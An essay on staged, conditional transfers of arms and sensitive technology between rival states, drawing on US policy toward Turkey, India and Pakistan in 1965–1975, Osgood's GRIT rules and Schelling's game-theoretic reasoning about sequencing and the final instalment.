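# Staged and conditional release of military technology between rivals, with verification

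## What a staged release is and who takes part

In a staged, conditional release, one state hands over arms or sensitive technology in instalments, and each instalment depends on what the other side has done. Governments use it when they want something from the recipient, or from the recipient's enemy, but trust neither enough to deliver everything at once. The goods have included fighter aircraft, spare parts, manufacturing methods and, recently, the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI).

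In one example, the U.S. Congress partly lifted its arms embargo on Turkey in October 1975 through *Public Law 94-104* (1975). It had imposed the embargo after Turkey invaded Cyprus. The law let Turkey receive weapons it had contracted for by 5 February of that year and buy again from private American firms, but only while it observed the cease-fire on Cyprus, sent no additional forces there and moved no American-supplied weapons to the island. New government sales had to wait for a further act of Congress, and free military aid remained shut off. The White House file on the act, *Enrolled Bill S. 2230* (1975), includes a House committee's figure of $184.9 million for goods that Turkey had bought but not received. President Ford (1975), in *Statement on Passage of a Bill To Improve United States Relations*, called the measure "an essential first step".

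In such an arrangement, the supplier is the state that releases the technology, the recipient is the state that gets it, and the rival is the state that feels threatened by the release. A stage is one instalment, with its own content, condition and check. Turkey's undelivered purchases made up one stage, and the new government sales would make up another.

### Three situations

*To arm or to ally?* (Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper, 2016) describes the dilemma of an outside supplier that arms one of two rivals. If the supplier gives too little, the recipient fears abandonment, meaning inadequate help in a crisis, but if it gives too much, it risks entrapment, meaning being dragged into a war it does not want. The paper assumes that the supplier wants to preserve the status quo as cheaply as possible, while the recipient wants the largest commitment it can get. Arms suit such a supplier because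 it can change their quantity and type over time, which is hard to do with a treaty of alliance. On this theory, the supplier should send arms in bulk when the local military balance runs against the recipient and hold back when the recipient is already stronger. The evidence comes from American dealings with only two recipients, Taiwan and Israel, mostly in the 1970s, so the theory is more useful for understanding motives than as a general rule.

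In this first situation the rival usually signs nothing, yet it has the most to lose. It wants the flow stopped or limited. Weapons suited to attack alarm it most. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues point out that the rival may take such weapons as a sign that the supplier approves of an attack, or may blame the supplier for an attack and retaliate against it. Scholars disagree about the size of these dangers. Craft describes both positions in a study of arms transfers and war between 1950 and 1992. Some scholars hold that suppliers get drawn into their customers' wars and that arms imports feed arms races. Others hold that the trade is ordinary business, or even helps to keep the peace through mutual deterrence.

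A supplier may also arm both sides of a rivalry. In 2015 Israel received 55 percent of American foreign military financing, which is US government money for buying American arms, and its former enemy Egypt received 23 percent. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues argue that arming both sides lets a supplier extract concessions from each and leaves each unsure whom it would back in a crisis, which should make both more cautious. The worst outcome for the supplier is a war in which both sides use its weapons. Each recipient fears that the other will get more, or get it sooner, and so compares every stage with what its rival has received. The Turkish measure is another example, since Greece was also an American ally, and in the same act Congress asked the President to open talks with Athens on its most urgent military and economic needs.

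Or the supplier may be releasing technology to its own rival, as the United States does when it lets China buy AI chips. The two sides have few interests in common. The supplier wants revenue or a concession, and fears losing its lead. The recipient wants to be able to make the goods itself eventually, and has reason to fear depending on an adversary who can cut it off. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) is the classic American treatment of this problem. A task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments wrote it for the Pentagon, with the Communist countries in mind, after studying airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. The task force proposed judging an export by the buyer's existing technology as well as by the item itself. The United States would refuse the export if it would be a revolutionary advance for the receiving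 country, and consider it if the advance would be only evolutionary. The task force also advised releasing to neutral countries only what Washington would be willing to give directly to Communist ones, because it expected know-how to spread from one to the other. It said much less about reciprocity, noting only that states might swap technology for technology and recommending a search for fields in which the United States was behind.

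### Why promises are not enough

In all three situations the parties face a commitment problem. Both could gain from a bargain, but neither can bind itself to keep its side once the other has done its part. In *Why Some Persistent Problems Persist*, Powell (2019) describes research on client states, foreign aid and proxy wars as broadly emphasising this limited power to commit, along with moral hazard, the temptation to shirk or take risks when someone else bears the consequences.

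Suppose a supplier offers a country a hundred aircraft in return for withdrawing its army from disputed land. If the supplier delivers first, the recipient can keep both the aircraft and the land. If the recipient withdraws first, the supplier can keep the aircraft. Both sides can foresee this, so they may make no deal, even though both would prefer the exchange to the status quo. In a staged release, the supplier sends the aircraft in ten lots of ten, each in return for a tenth of the withdrawal. A side that cheats gains a tenth of what it was promised but loses the remaining stages. Staging reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because at the last stage there is nothing left to withhold except spare parts, repairs and the next contract.

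That remainder matters a good deal, because a supplier cannot recall what it has delivered. It can only stop sending what the recipient still needs. Paul (1992), in *Influence through Arms Transfers*, names the usual means as withholding promised shipments and restricting spare parts, and thinks an embargo can work when the recipient depends on a single supplier or urgently needs a weapon that only one supplier can provide. Know-how leaves no such handle. The Defense Science Board called its release "an irreversible decision", and added that the receiver gains a competence on which it can build further. An air force that has bought a jet engine comes back for parts. A country that has learned to design and build the engine need not. (Nearly half of the task force's members came from industry, and its advice to free most finished products from control will have pleased exporters, but the distinction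 between product and know-how holds whoever benefits from it.)

The same distinction applies to AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and its weights are the numbers that make it up. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer, so handing them over is as final as teaching someone to build the engine. Hosted access, in which the model stays on its owner's computers, is closer to supplying spare parts, because the owner can limit, log or withdraw it.

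The recipient, by contrast, worries that the next delivery will never come, and this worry has a basis in American law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*, contracts for government sales must allow the United States to cancel or suspend them in "unusual or compelling circumstances" if the national interest requires it, and the Secretary of State may revoke a commercial export licence without notice. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, the Reagan administration held back four F-16 fighters due for delivery, then ten more and two F-15s, and released them all in August. Turkey had earlier faced a longer wait. In July 1975, President Ford complained to Congress, in a letter quoted in the White House file, that Turkey could not take possession even of goods it had paid for, and that trust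 had suffered badly. A recipient with that experience will discount later stages and press for a large first one, which a cautious supplier does not want to give.

Neither side can see everything the other does. A supplier may attach an end-use agreement, which limits how and against whom the recipient may use the arms, but Yarhi-Milo and colleagues warn that recipients can break such agreements in a crisis and that suppliers may struggle to verify a breach. The Defense Science Board advised against using end-use statements at all for manufacturing know-how. Better inspection would not settle every dispute, because some of the rules are vague. American law allows recipients to use arms for "legitimate self-defense" and "internal security" but defines neither term. Between 1976, when the arms export law was rewritten, and a Congressional Research Service survey in 2012, Presidents reported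 several times that a recipient "may" have broken its agreement. Some deliveries were paused, but neither the Presidents nor Congress ever formally found that a recipient had broken its agreement. The recipient and the rival also lack some information. The Stimson Center's *Emerging Trends in the Trump Approach to Security Cooperation* notes that the quantity and value of American government sales too small for notification to Congress are not public.

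Staging also depends on the recipient wanting the next stage more than what it must give up to get it. Paul, following the economist Albert Hirschman, measures a supplier's leverage by how much the recipient would lose if supplies stopped, and expects more leverage when the recipient relies on grants or loans than when it pays cash. But when the supplier needs the recipient, the recipient can have the leverage. In February 1980, weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter offered neighbouring Pakistan $400 million in military and economic aid. Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, called it "peanuts", and in 1981 the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion.

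Suppliers also fear that a recipient who dislikes the conditions will buy elsewhere. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* finds this belief widespread in Washington and insufficiently examined. *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on Iraq and Pakistan, argues that a recipient may respond to a cut in supply by leaving the supplier, giving in, bargaining or enduring the cut. Its choice depends on whether another source can provide the weapons it needs and whether it believes the supplier cares about its security or supports it only when convenient. If that is right, a clumsy suspension harms the supplier beyond the current stage, because it changes what the recipient believes about all the later ones.

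### Channels of transfer

Arms reach a recipient through different channels, and the channel determines who pays and who can stop the supply. Grant aid is arms or training that the supplier gives free. In a government-to-government sale, the supplier's government sells the arms for cash or on credit. The American version is the Foreign Military Sales programme, in which the State Department approves each case, the Defense Department carries it out, and the two governments sign a letter setting the terms. In a commercial sale, a private manufacturer sells directly to the foreign buyer under an export licence from the manufacturer's own government.

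The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) puts the total value of transfers through the American government-sales system in fiscal 2024 at $117.9 billion. Foreign buyers paid for $96.9 billion of that. The United States paid the remaining $21 billion on other countries' behalf, through the same offices and much of the same paperwork, so some transfers that look like sales are aid. Licensed commercial sales are larger. Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025* reports $226.8 billion of them, out of total sales of $331.2 billion. However, the commercial figure counts sales the State Department authorised, and firms do not deliver everything they are authorised to sell.

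After delivery, the supplier carries out end-use monitoring, in which officials check that the items are where they should be and that the recipient is using them as agreed. They mainly look for diversion, which occurs when an item is passed to a user or put to a use that the supplier did not approve.

### Conditions, reciprocal steps and assurances

Anyone designing a staged release has to distinguish between conditions, reciprocal steps and assurances, which negotiators often confuse. A condition is a requirement that must hold before a stage goes ahead or for as long as it continues, such as the cease-fire on Cyprus. A reciprocal step is the action that the supplier expects from the other side in response to a stage. In 1975 Congress hoped for progress towards a Cyprus settlement and required a report on it every sixty days, but it did not make delivery of the goods already bought depend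 on that progress. An assurance is a promise about future conduct. Under American law, a country that has lost its right to buy arms because of a violation must have stopped the violation and must assure the President that it will not happen again before it can regain that right. A private assurance is a promise that a government gives in confidence and that is left out of the published terms.

Conditions, reciprocal steps and assurances differ in when officials can check them. Officials can check today whether a condition holds. They can confirm a reciprocal step once the other side has taken it, provided the supplier said beforehand what it wanted; Paul counts an attempt at influence as successful only if the recipient changes a policy in line with wishes the supplier expressed before the arms deal or along with the delivery. With an assurance, officials have nothing to confirm until somebody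 breaks it.

A milestone is a defined act that triggers the next stage once the supplier has verified it. Snapback is a procedure that restores lifted restrictions without needing new agreement from all the parties.

The designer of a release therefore has six decisions to make, and their order matters because each limits the options for the next. The first three are how to divide the release into stages, which side moves first, and whether each stage is sold, supplied on credit or given as a grant. The designer then decides which terms to publish and which to leave to private assurances, how to check what happens to delivered items, and what evidence is needed to start the next stage or stop the whole release.

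## Dividing the release into stages

A supplier can divide a release by type of goods, quantity, performance or delivery date. The choice affects the balance between recipient and rival, and how much control the supplier keeps after delivery.

### Where to cut

Non-lethal equipment, such as radios, trucks and parachutes, is the mildest type. It adds no firepower, though it helps an army move and communicate. Other countries usually sell it too, so threatening to stop supplying it gives the supplier little leverage. Spare parts are harder to judge because their effect depends on how many of the recipient's weapons are idle. A cheap part that gets a grounded fighter flying again adds a whole fighter to the recipient's working force. But parts wear out and the recipient has to come back for more, so spares give the supplier more lasting leverage than most other goods.

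The rival has had time to foresee how items already under contract will change the balance. The supplier can hold these items back until they leave port, but the recipient has often paid for them, regards delivery as a debt, and is unlikely to make a concession to get its own property. New weapons change the balance most and fastest. After delivery, the supplier can only degrade them by withholding parts and ammunition, which may take longer than a war. Production technology changes the balance slowly, since factories and skills take years to build. But once the recipient has learned the methods, the supplier has nothing left to withhold, as the Defense Science Board warned.

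A staged release is easiest to check when it is divided by quantity. If a supplier delivers a hundred aircraft in ten lots of ten, the military balance shifts gradually, and the supplier keeps whatever it has not delivered. The lots do not all shift the balance equally, because a full squadron can do things that a few scattered replacements can't. A supplier can also divide the release by performance, sending an older or shorter-range model first and keeping the better version for later. This reassures the rival only while the recipient cannot make the upgrade itself. A third option is to delay delivery, which leaves the eventual balance unchanged but gives the rival time to prepare and the supplier time to watch how the recipient behaves. The supplier has full control until the delivery date, and afterwards only as much as the type of goods allows.

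### The embargo of 1965 and the offer to Ayub

American policy towards India and Pakistan between 1965 and 1975 used most of these ways of dividing a release. Between 1954 and 1965 the United States had given Pakistan more than $630 million in military grants for weapons. India had received over $90 million in grants after its 1962 border war with China, mainly for communications and transport equipment. When India and Pakistan went to war in 1965, the United States embargoed military supplies to both on 8 September, according to *Military Assistance and Arms Sales to Pakistan* (1972), a report by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office.

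The embargo applied to both countries but hurt Pakistan more. India's foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, later told the upper house of his parliament that the United States had been providing practically all of Pakistan's military equipment (Rajya Sabha, *Supply of U.S. Arms to Pakistan*, 1967). An army that depends so heavily on one supplier starts to run down when the spare parts stop, and India's army had much less to lose. In February 1966 the United States began a first stage of release, in which both countries could again buy non-lethal goods, for cash or on credit, with officials deciding case by case.

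The next candidate for release was spare parts for weapons, and the American ambassadors disagreed about it. In June 1966 Chester Bowles, in New Delhi, argued for releasing only non-lethal goods. He warned in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that supplying lethal equipment to Pakistan would sharply damage the American position in India. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* reported that Eugene Locke, in Pakistan, considered spare parts critical to relations there and expected the harm in India to pass.

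In October 1966 Washington tried to find out what Pakistan would concede in return for the spares. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan* (1966), which shares its title with several later telegrams, contains Locke's instructions for a private talk with Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan. Locke was to ask what Ayub would do about force levels, arms purchases and defence spending, and to say that any easing of US restrictions assumed limits on Pakistan's arms supply from China. The department also encouraged Locke to revive an idea for secret talks on arms limits and other disputes, including Kashmir. Ayub and India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, would each name a trusted representative, and the representatives would meet, preferably outside South Asia.

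In return, Washington had a modest offer in mind. It would sell Pakistan weapons spares for cash, but only those Pakistan could not readily get elsewhere in the West, and it would supply no complete weapons. It envisaged a ceiling of $8 million for spares of all kinds. Locke could not disclose this offer in the first round. He could say only that American help depended on what Ayub was prepared to give, so Ayub had to decide on a concession without knowing what he would get for it.

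There was some reason for hope. In an earlier bargain over economic aid, Pakistan had accepted the idea of a ceiling on its defence budget, though American officials complained in the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy Office in Pakistan* that it was still expanding its forces, partly with Chinese arms. India's ambassador in Washington had also promised restraint, but only as far as the threat his government felt it faced would allow, according to the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India*.

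For some months the secret talks looked possible. According to a footnote to another State Department telegram to the embassy in India, Pakistan's foreign secretary told Locke in November 1966 that India's foreign minister had made a tentative approach and that Pakistan's High Commissioner in New Delhi had instructions to follow it up. In January 1967 Ayub said in a speech that both countries should divert resources from arms to food. Chagla wrote on 2 March to propose a meeting on the subject. Pakistan replied that it would discuss arms only together with the political disputes, particularly Kashmir.

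The reply annoyed Washington. Even so, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, in the State Department's telegram to Locke of 11 March 1967, advised against linking the reply directly to the pending decision on supplies. Locke was only to remind Ayub discreetly that American help was "not unrelated" to both countries' interest in limiting the arms race. Ayub answered that arms talks without Kashmir were politically impossible, but he did not rule out secret talks.

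The United States still agreed to sell the spares a few weeks later. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Pakistan to the Department of State* (1967), Locke reported that Ayub reacted with optimism about secret meetings. But a senior Pakistani official had just visited India and heard from a prominent Indian friend that serious discussion of Kashmir was politically impossible there. Gandhi was willing to listen to the official but not to comment. At the end of May, Chagla told parliament that the response to his letter had been "very negative" and that he had sent another. When the State Department reviewed its policy late that year, it listed several successes, but not an agreement on arms limits.

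The United States hinted that it would allow the purchase of a few million dollars' worth of parts in return for a step that neither India nor Pakistan could easily take without making concessions on Kashmir. It then allowed the purchase even though the step had not been taken.

### The policy of April 1967

The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan* of spring 1967 sets out the new policy, which combined several types of stage. Grant aid would end, apart from a small training programme, and the American military missions would leave both countries by a target date of 1 July. Pakistan could ask to buy spares for lethal weapons case by case, for cash, and could still seek credit for non-lethal equipment. Washington would also consider requests to buy American-controlled weapons from third countries. India got $17 million in credit, at 3 per cent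 over ten years, to complete a military project called Star Sapphire. On paper, the United States would sell to Pakistan only when the sale would contribute to arms limitation or lower defence spending. The policy did not specify a value for the spares Pakistan could buy.

Washington asked Bowles to point out in New Delhi that the decision ended grants to Pakistan and, in substance, a military relationship dating from 1954. The Indian government still said that the decision would "imperil peace in this subcontinent", according to *U.S. Withdraws Military Aid* (1967), an agency report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Chagla told parliament that only Pakistan benefited, because India had acquired no significant quantity of American arms, and that supplying spares was as good as supplying new equipment.

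Chagla was facing members who accused his government of letting itself be outwitted, so he had reason to put the danger strongly. As far as he knew, Pakistan had not yet asked for or received any spares under the new policy. But he was right that a rule letting both countries buy parts for American weapons mostly helped the country that had the weapons, just as the embargo had mostly hurt it. To affect both countries equally in such a case, a supplier has to offer them different terms. The Star Sapphire credit was a move in that direction, but it did nothing about the Pakistani tanks and aircraft that worried India.

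Pakistan's government, then based in Rawalpindi, saw the same stage as partly making up for a loss. Ayub told Locke that he wanted tanks and other equipment to fill gaps and replace worn-out items, without increasing force levels. Locke judged that the government found the policy "moderately satisfactory", and thought its confidence would now depend on a quick American answer to its request for lethal spares. Pakistan wanted the spares to restore its forces, which is what India feared they would do.

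In a late 1967 telegram to the embassy in India, State Department officials reviewed the policy and credited it with helping Ayub to contain his relations with China and making possible a small cut in Pakistan's defence budget. They also noted India's firm commitment to retire at least one obsolete aircraft for every British-built Hunter it brought into service. The officials were defending their own policy, and they did not show that the budget cut depended on it. They admitted that Washington lacked "decisive influence" over either country's arms decisions, and that refusing a sale might drive the buyer to another supplier. India had misled them about Soviet SU-7 aircraft. Bowles thought the policy was not achieving its objectives.

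Control over third-country sales was the hardest part to verify. The Americans believed they had helped to hold up a West German sale of Patton tanks to Pakistan. But in 1969 India's foreign minister, Dinesh Singh, told the lower house that newspapers had reported a claim by an American congressman (Lok Sabha 1969). The congressman had said that 90 surplus F-86 fighters reached Pakistan from West Germany through Iran in early 1966, during the embargo. This evidence is third-hand, but if the claim was true, those aircraft helped Pakistan more than the non-lethal sales Washington was then permitting.

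### The "one-time" exception

In 1970, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* offered Nixon two ways to go further in selling arms to Pakistan. He could approve a single sale of a few weapons and otherwise keep the embargo, or he could let Pakistan continue to buy replacements for American weapons lost through normal wear. Kissinger expected critics to say that replacement would lead to newer models, with F-104 or F-5 fighters taking the place of worn-out F-86s. Nixon chose the single sale.

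The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Kissinger described the package to Pakistan's ambassador in June 1970. Pakistan could buy 300 armoured personnel carriers, four anti-submarine patrol aircraft, seven B-57 bombers, and either twelve F-104G or F-5 fighters or six replacement F-104As. The terms were cash, though Kissinger named no price. He left out tanks because he feared that Congress would respond with a law blocking any deal. He called the sale a one-time exception that did not preclude others. When the ambassador asked when another might be possible, Kissinger gave him no specific grounds for hope.

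India heard only a general description of a few aircraft, mostly replacements, and some armoured transport vehicles. Ambassador Kenneth Keating had wanted to give more detail. He reported in the State Department's *Telegram 12174 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* (1970) that the acting foreign secretary, S. K. Banerji, first asked what the exception meant for sales by third countries, because he worried that American-controlled tanks might reach Pakistan that way. Banerji expressed regret when he learned that Pakistan would get complete items, not only parts. Keating suspected that Banerji thought Washington had lifted "some but not all of the veils" from its policy. When Keating said that the Soviet Union was supplying Pakistan with far more, Banerji replied that it was American aircraft and tanks that Pakistan had used against India in 1965.

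According to the State Department's *Telegram 7754 From the Embassy in Pakistan to the Department of State* (1970), Pakistani officials were pleased, but the defence secretary immediately raised his government's financial problems and asked about credit, which was not available.

Fighting broke out inside Pakistan on 25 March 1971, before the United States had delivered the personnel carriers. Washington suspended the 1970 exception, stopped issuing new export licences and put a hold on deliveries from Pentagon stocks. It left existing licences in force, covering about $35 million in unshipped goods. The Comptroller General's auditors found that $3.8 million of goods had been shipped under them by the end of September. Pentagon agencies kept releasing spares for lethal weapons despite the hold. The Air Force alone sent $563,000 worth of parts between March and July, many of them for weapons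 that were out of action. The United States and Pakistan also signed new sales contracts worth $10.6 million after the fighting began, though the State Department issued no export licences for those. Although spares are in principle the easiest goods to cut off, the department did not revoke all outstanding licences until 8 November, more than seven months after the fighting began.

### Reopening in 1973 and 1975

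By 1972 the embargo was holding up goods that Pakistan already owned. A later Kissinger memorandum to Nixon under the same title lists about $935,000 in spares, which Pakistan was paying $1,500 a month to store in New York, and about $800,000 in aircraft engines that Pakistan had sent for overhaul. Kissinger had no doubt that the United States should return them, but he advised waiting until Congress had finished with an aid bill and the presidential election was over. Pakistan could do nothing to shorten this delay, so the delay gave it no reason to change its conduct.

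On 14 March 1973 Washington returned to the rules of April 1967. It released $1.1 million worth of engines, spares and parachutes, and the 300 personnel carriers on which Pakistan had made a down payment under the 1970 exception. Swaran Singh, by then India's foreign minister, gave the carriers' reported value as $13 million in the Lok Sabha's *Proposed resumption of U.S. Arms Supplies to Pakistan* (1973). Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the new ambassador in New Delhi, had accepted the release of the engines, spares and parachutes but opposed the release of the carriers. In a March 1973 memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger passed on Moynihan's warning that the carriers would have a "devastating" effect on relations with India. Nixon noted by hand that letting the balance tip too far towards India could lead to another war and to Chinese intervention.

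American officials said that the release would not change the ratio of strength between India and Pakistan, according to a 1973 report reprinted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2023). Swaran Singh told parliament that the carriers were lethal weapons, whatever Washington called the rest, and that the spares would put immobilised weapons back into use. His government then softened its tone. The State Department's *India, Pakistan, and US Arms*, an intelligence note written soon afterwards, noted that India had welcomed the restoration of $87 million in suspended economic credits. It predicted that the pace at which India improved relations would depend on the size of American arms sales to Pakistan. In Pakistan, President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto welcomed the decision but complained that the United States was still not meeting its obligations under the two countries' agreement.

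Bhutto pressed for more. Before his visit, the CIA (1975) told the president that Bhutto found the remaining embargo "discriminatory and illogical". Pakistan was an American ally, and Washington was selling arms to Iran. India objected again before the decision, and the US Embassy in New Delhi (1975) answered that Washington would not contribute to an arms race or alter the strategic balance. After Bhutto gave assurances about his intentions, the United States announced on 24 February 1975 that it was lifting the embargo on lethal sales to both countries.

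President Ford set the terms a month later in the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 289* (1975). Sales would be for cash, with no grants or credits, and officials would review each one. At least at first, the emphasis would be on weapons that "clearly enhance defensive capabilities". The same guidelines would cover transfers from third countries. Ford set no quantity or ceiling, but he ordered a report every six months on arms shipments to both countries from all sources, which would have let Washington compare its sales with Soviet, Chinese and French ones.

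### A test for a good division

Judging by this record, each stage of a release should be useful to the recipient by itself, easy enough to define that the parties can count it, and small compared with what the supplier is still withholding.

If a stage is useless without the next one, the recipient has little reason to give anything in return for it, and the supplier comes under pressure to finish. The spares of 1967 were useful only in weapons Pakistan already owned, so their price was a poor measure of their effect. Spares worth $8 million might have returned a few tanks to service or a great many. The engines and parts released in 1973 were useful, but releasing them could not win concessions from Pakistan, which already owned them.

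Counting in dollars therefore did not show how many Pakistani weapons would work again, which was what India most wanted to know. In 1967, when Pakistan wanted to buy M-47 tanks from West Germany, Washington asked more useful questions. It asked how buying spares would affect the number of American tanks in operation, how the German tanks would add to the total, and how many Chinese tanks Pakistan had. If Washington had set a limit on working tanks and applied it to every batch of spares, it would have had a stage that officials could measure by counting tanks. The 300 personnel carriers were easy to count, but in 1970 India did not receive the figures. In 1971 the United States itself lost track of what was leaving its depots.

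Each stage must be small because, after a delivery, the recipient has reason to cooperate only for what is still withheld. Let *W* be the value to the recipient of everything still withheld, *p* the recipient's estimate of its chance of getting it, and *c* what the recipient would lose by taking the step the supplier wants. The recipient has reason to take the step only if *pW* exceeds *c*. In 1967 Ayub stood to lose a lot, because he would have had to discuss arms with India while leaving Kashmir aside. Yet Washington told both governments that it did not foresee returning to the supply relationship of before September 1965, which left Ayub little to hope for after the spares. Washington lowered *p* again by calling the 1970 sale a one-time exception, despite what Kissinger said about possible later ones. The 1975 decision made the whole range of weapons available at once, and Pakistan could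 already buy modern arms from France and China. Washington still clearly withheld only grants and credit, and Pakistan had been asking for credit since 1970.

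## Deciding who moves first

Once a supplier has divided a release into stages, either one side has to move first or both have to act at the same time. In 1966 Washington asked Ayub Khan to go first, and in 1967 it went first itself by agreeing to sell him the spares.

The side that moves first risks getting nothing in return. Simultaneous exchange seems fairest, but it suits only acts that both sides can carry out quickly, observe and reverse. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gives an example from the Berlin crisis of the early 1960s, when American and Soviet tanks lined up almost touching and then pulled back in stages. Exchanging fighter aircraft for a troop withdrawal, however, takes months or years, and one side will nearly always have done more than the other.

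Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, models this commitment problem as a two-player game. The player who moves second has a reason to cheat. If one player can bind himself to keep the bargain, the other can safely go first. If they must move simultaneously, both need to be able to bind themselves. The side with the more believable promise should therefore move second. This is a problem for an American administration that wants the recipient to perform first, because American arms contracts reserve the right to cancel, which makes the American promise less believable.

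### Osgood's rules for a unilateral step

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, worked out in the early 1960s what a state could do when neither side trusted the other enough to bargain. He called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. (Other writers expand it as graduated reciprocation in tension reduction.) One state takes a series of small conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement, and enlarges them as its opponent responds. Osgood gives ten rules, the first four to protect the state that starts, the next three to draw a response, and the last three to show that the steps are genuine:

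1. Keep enough nuclear forces to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Osgood treats them as a secure base from which a state can afford limited risks.
2. Keep enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack, and start in the regions where tension is lowest.
3. Fit the risk of each step to the opponent's responses so far. If the opponent reciprocates, take a larger step; if not, take another of about the same size.
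4. Vary the kind and the place of the steps, so that no one part of the defences becomes weak and the opponent does not feel pushed repeatedly at the same point.
5. Make the intention to reduce tension plain, and do not mix the steps with threats. Osgood thought that threats and conciliation each destroy the credibility of the other.
6. Announce each step publicly some time before taking it, as part of a declared policy.
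7. Invite the opponent to reciprocate, but leave the form open. An exact demand implies punishment for refusing it.
8. Carry out every announced step on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything.
9. Continue for a considerable time, even without a response.
10. Choose steps that the opponent can verify and can hardly misread.

Osgood's 1962 book included another rule, quoted in the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), that the opponent should be unable to predict the type, place or time of an initiative before it is announced. The 1983 list omits this rule.

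These rules only partly fit a conditional release of arms. A supplier that names the exact act required for the next stage breaks the seventh rule, and one that holds back an announced delivery until the recipient performs breaks the eighth. GRIT is therefore more useful for opening a negotiation than for running the exchange that follows. The ninth rule is more dangerous for a supplier of arms than for the states Osgood had in mind. A state that pauses its nuclear tests can resume them if nobody responds, but a supplier that keeps sending small lots of aircraft without a response will eventually have delivered an air force. A supplier that wants to make a unilateral gesture towards the recipient's rival would do better to announce a delay in one delivery, which it can reverse.

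Osgood's main evidence from outside the laboratory came from the summer of 1963. On 10 June President Kennedy announced that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country tested. Five days later the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev welcomed the decision and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of Kennedy's announcement the two governments had agreed on a hotline, and later in the year they signed a treaty banning tests above ground. Osgood judged that each side reciprocated most of the other's steps, roughly in proportion.

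It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* says that he was familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher who credits both Kennedy and George H. W. Bush with using GRIT, notes that the guide to Kennedy's papers lists the book, including a copy sent in by a man in Ann Arbor. But according to Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had only recently heard of GRIT in the 1980s, and he said then that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The book's presence in the files does not outweigh Bundy's account. The exchange is still evidence that a rival may respond to a unilateral step, but the Cuban missile crisis of the previous autumn had given both leaders a strong reason to respond anyway, and neither side gave up anything that limited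 its later options.

Moving first gave Washington control of only the first step, and the exchange ended in a way that Osgood's critics had not predicted. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose study of the episode the magazine quotes, found that the Soviet Union began to make offers of its own. Washington then had to match them or be blamed for spoiling the mood. With West Germany objecting and an election year coming, the Americans had slowed down by autumn.

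### Small steps and the last instalment

Schelling's case for gradual exchange depends less on goodwill. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. The second may keep his money after the first gives, so neither is willing to go first. If they divide the gifts into many small contributions and take turns, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither risks more than one contribution. Dividing a deal makes it resemble a long relationship, in which someone who cheats today loses business tomorrow. For the same reason, Schelling recommends settling minor matters first, for practice, and advises adversaries not to let their disputes be reduced to one enormous issue, which would leave nothing small to trade.

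Suppose a technology is released in ten instalments, each worth 10 to the recipient, and the step the supplier wants in return for each leaves the recipient worse off by 6. The supplier delivers first and stops for good if the recipient fails to respond. By skipping a step, the recipient saves 6 but loses a net gain of 4 in every later round. With five instalments still to come, those gains total 20, far more than the 6 saved. With two to come, they total 8, which is still more than 6.

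After the tenth and last instalment, the recipient has nothing more to gain, so it withholds its payment of 6. A supplier that foresees this will not send the tenth. The ninth then becomes the last, so the supplier will not send that either, and so on back to the first. The supplier therefore sends nothing. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It depends on both sides knowing which instalment is the last and expecting the other to reason in the same way.

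One remedy is to leave the number of rounds open. Suppose each completed round is followed, with probability *q*, by another on the same terms. A compliant recipient can then expect future gains of 4*q*/(1 − *q*). It has reason to comply if those gains are at least 6, which requires *q* to be at least 0.6.

The other remedy is for the supplier to keep providing something after the last instalment, such as spares and maintenance, on condition that the recipient has taken every step. If this supply is worth more to the recipient than the 6 it would save by cheating, it will take the final step in return for the tenth instalment. The supplier can then safely send that instalment, and the unravelling never begins. Suppose the supply is worth 8. The recipient comes out 2 ahead by taking the final step, provided it is sure of getting the supply. If it thinks the chance of getting the supply is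 below three in four, it is better off cheating, because 8 × 0.75 is 6. The supply must also have no known end date, or the same problem will return on that date.

Dividing the release into stages reduces how much the continuing supply must be worth for this remedy to work. If the supplier delivered all ten instalments at once and then waited for all ten steps, the recipient could save 60 by cheating, so the continuing supply would have to be worth more than 60. With ten stages it only has to be worth more than 6, and with twenty, more than 3. The remedy works for aircraft and for hosted access to an AI model, but not for manufacturing know-how.

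If the recipient instead performs before each delivery, the supplier can cheat at the end by accepting the tenth step and withholding the tenth instalment. A recipient that expects this will refuse the last step, and the bargain unravels as before unless the supplier has a reputation or a continuing business to protect.

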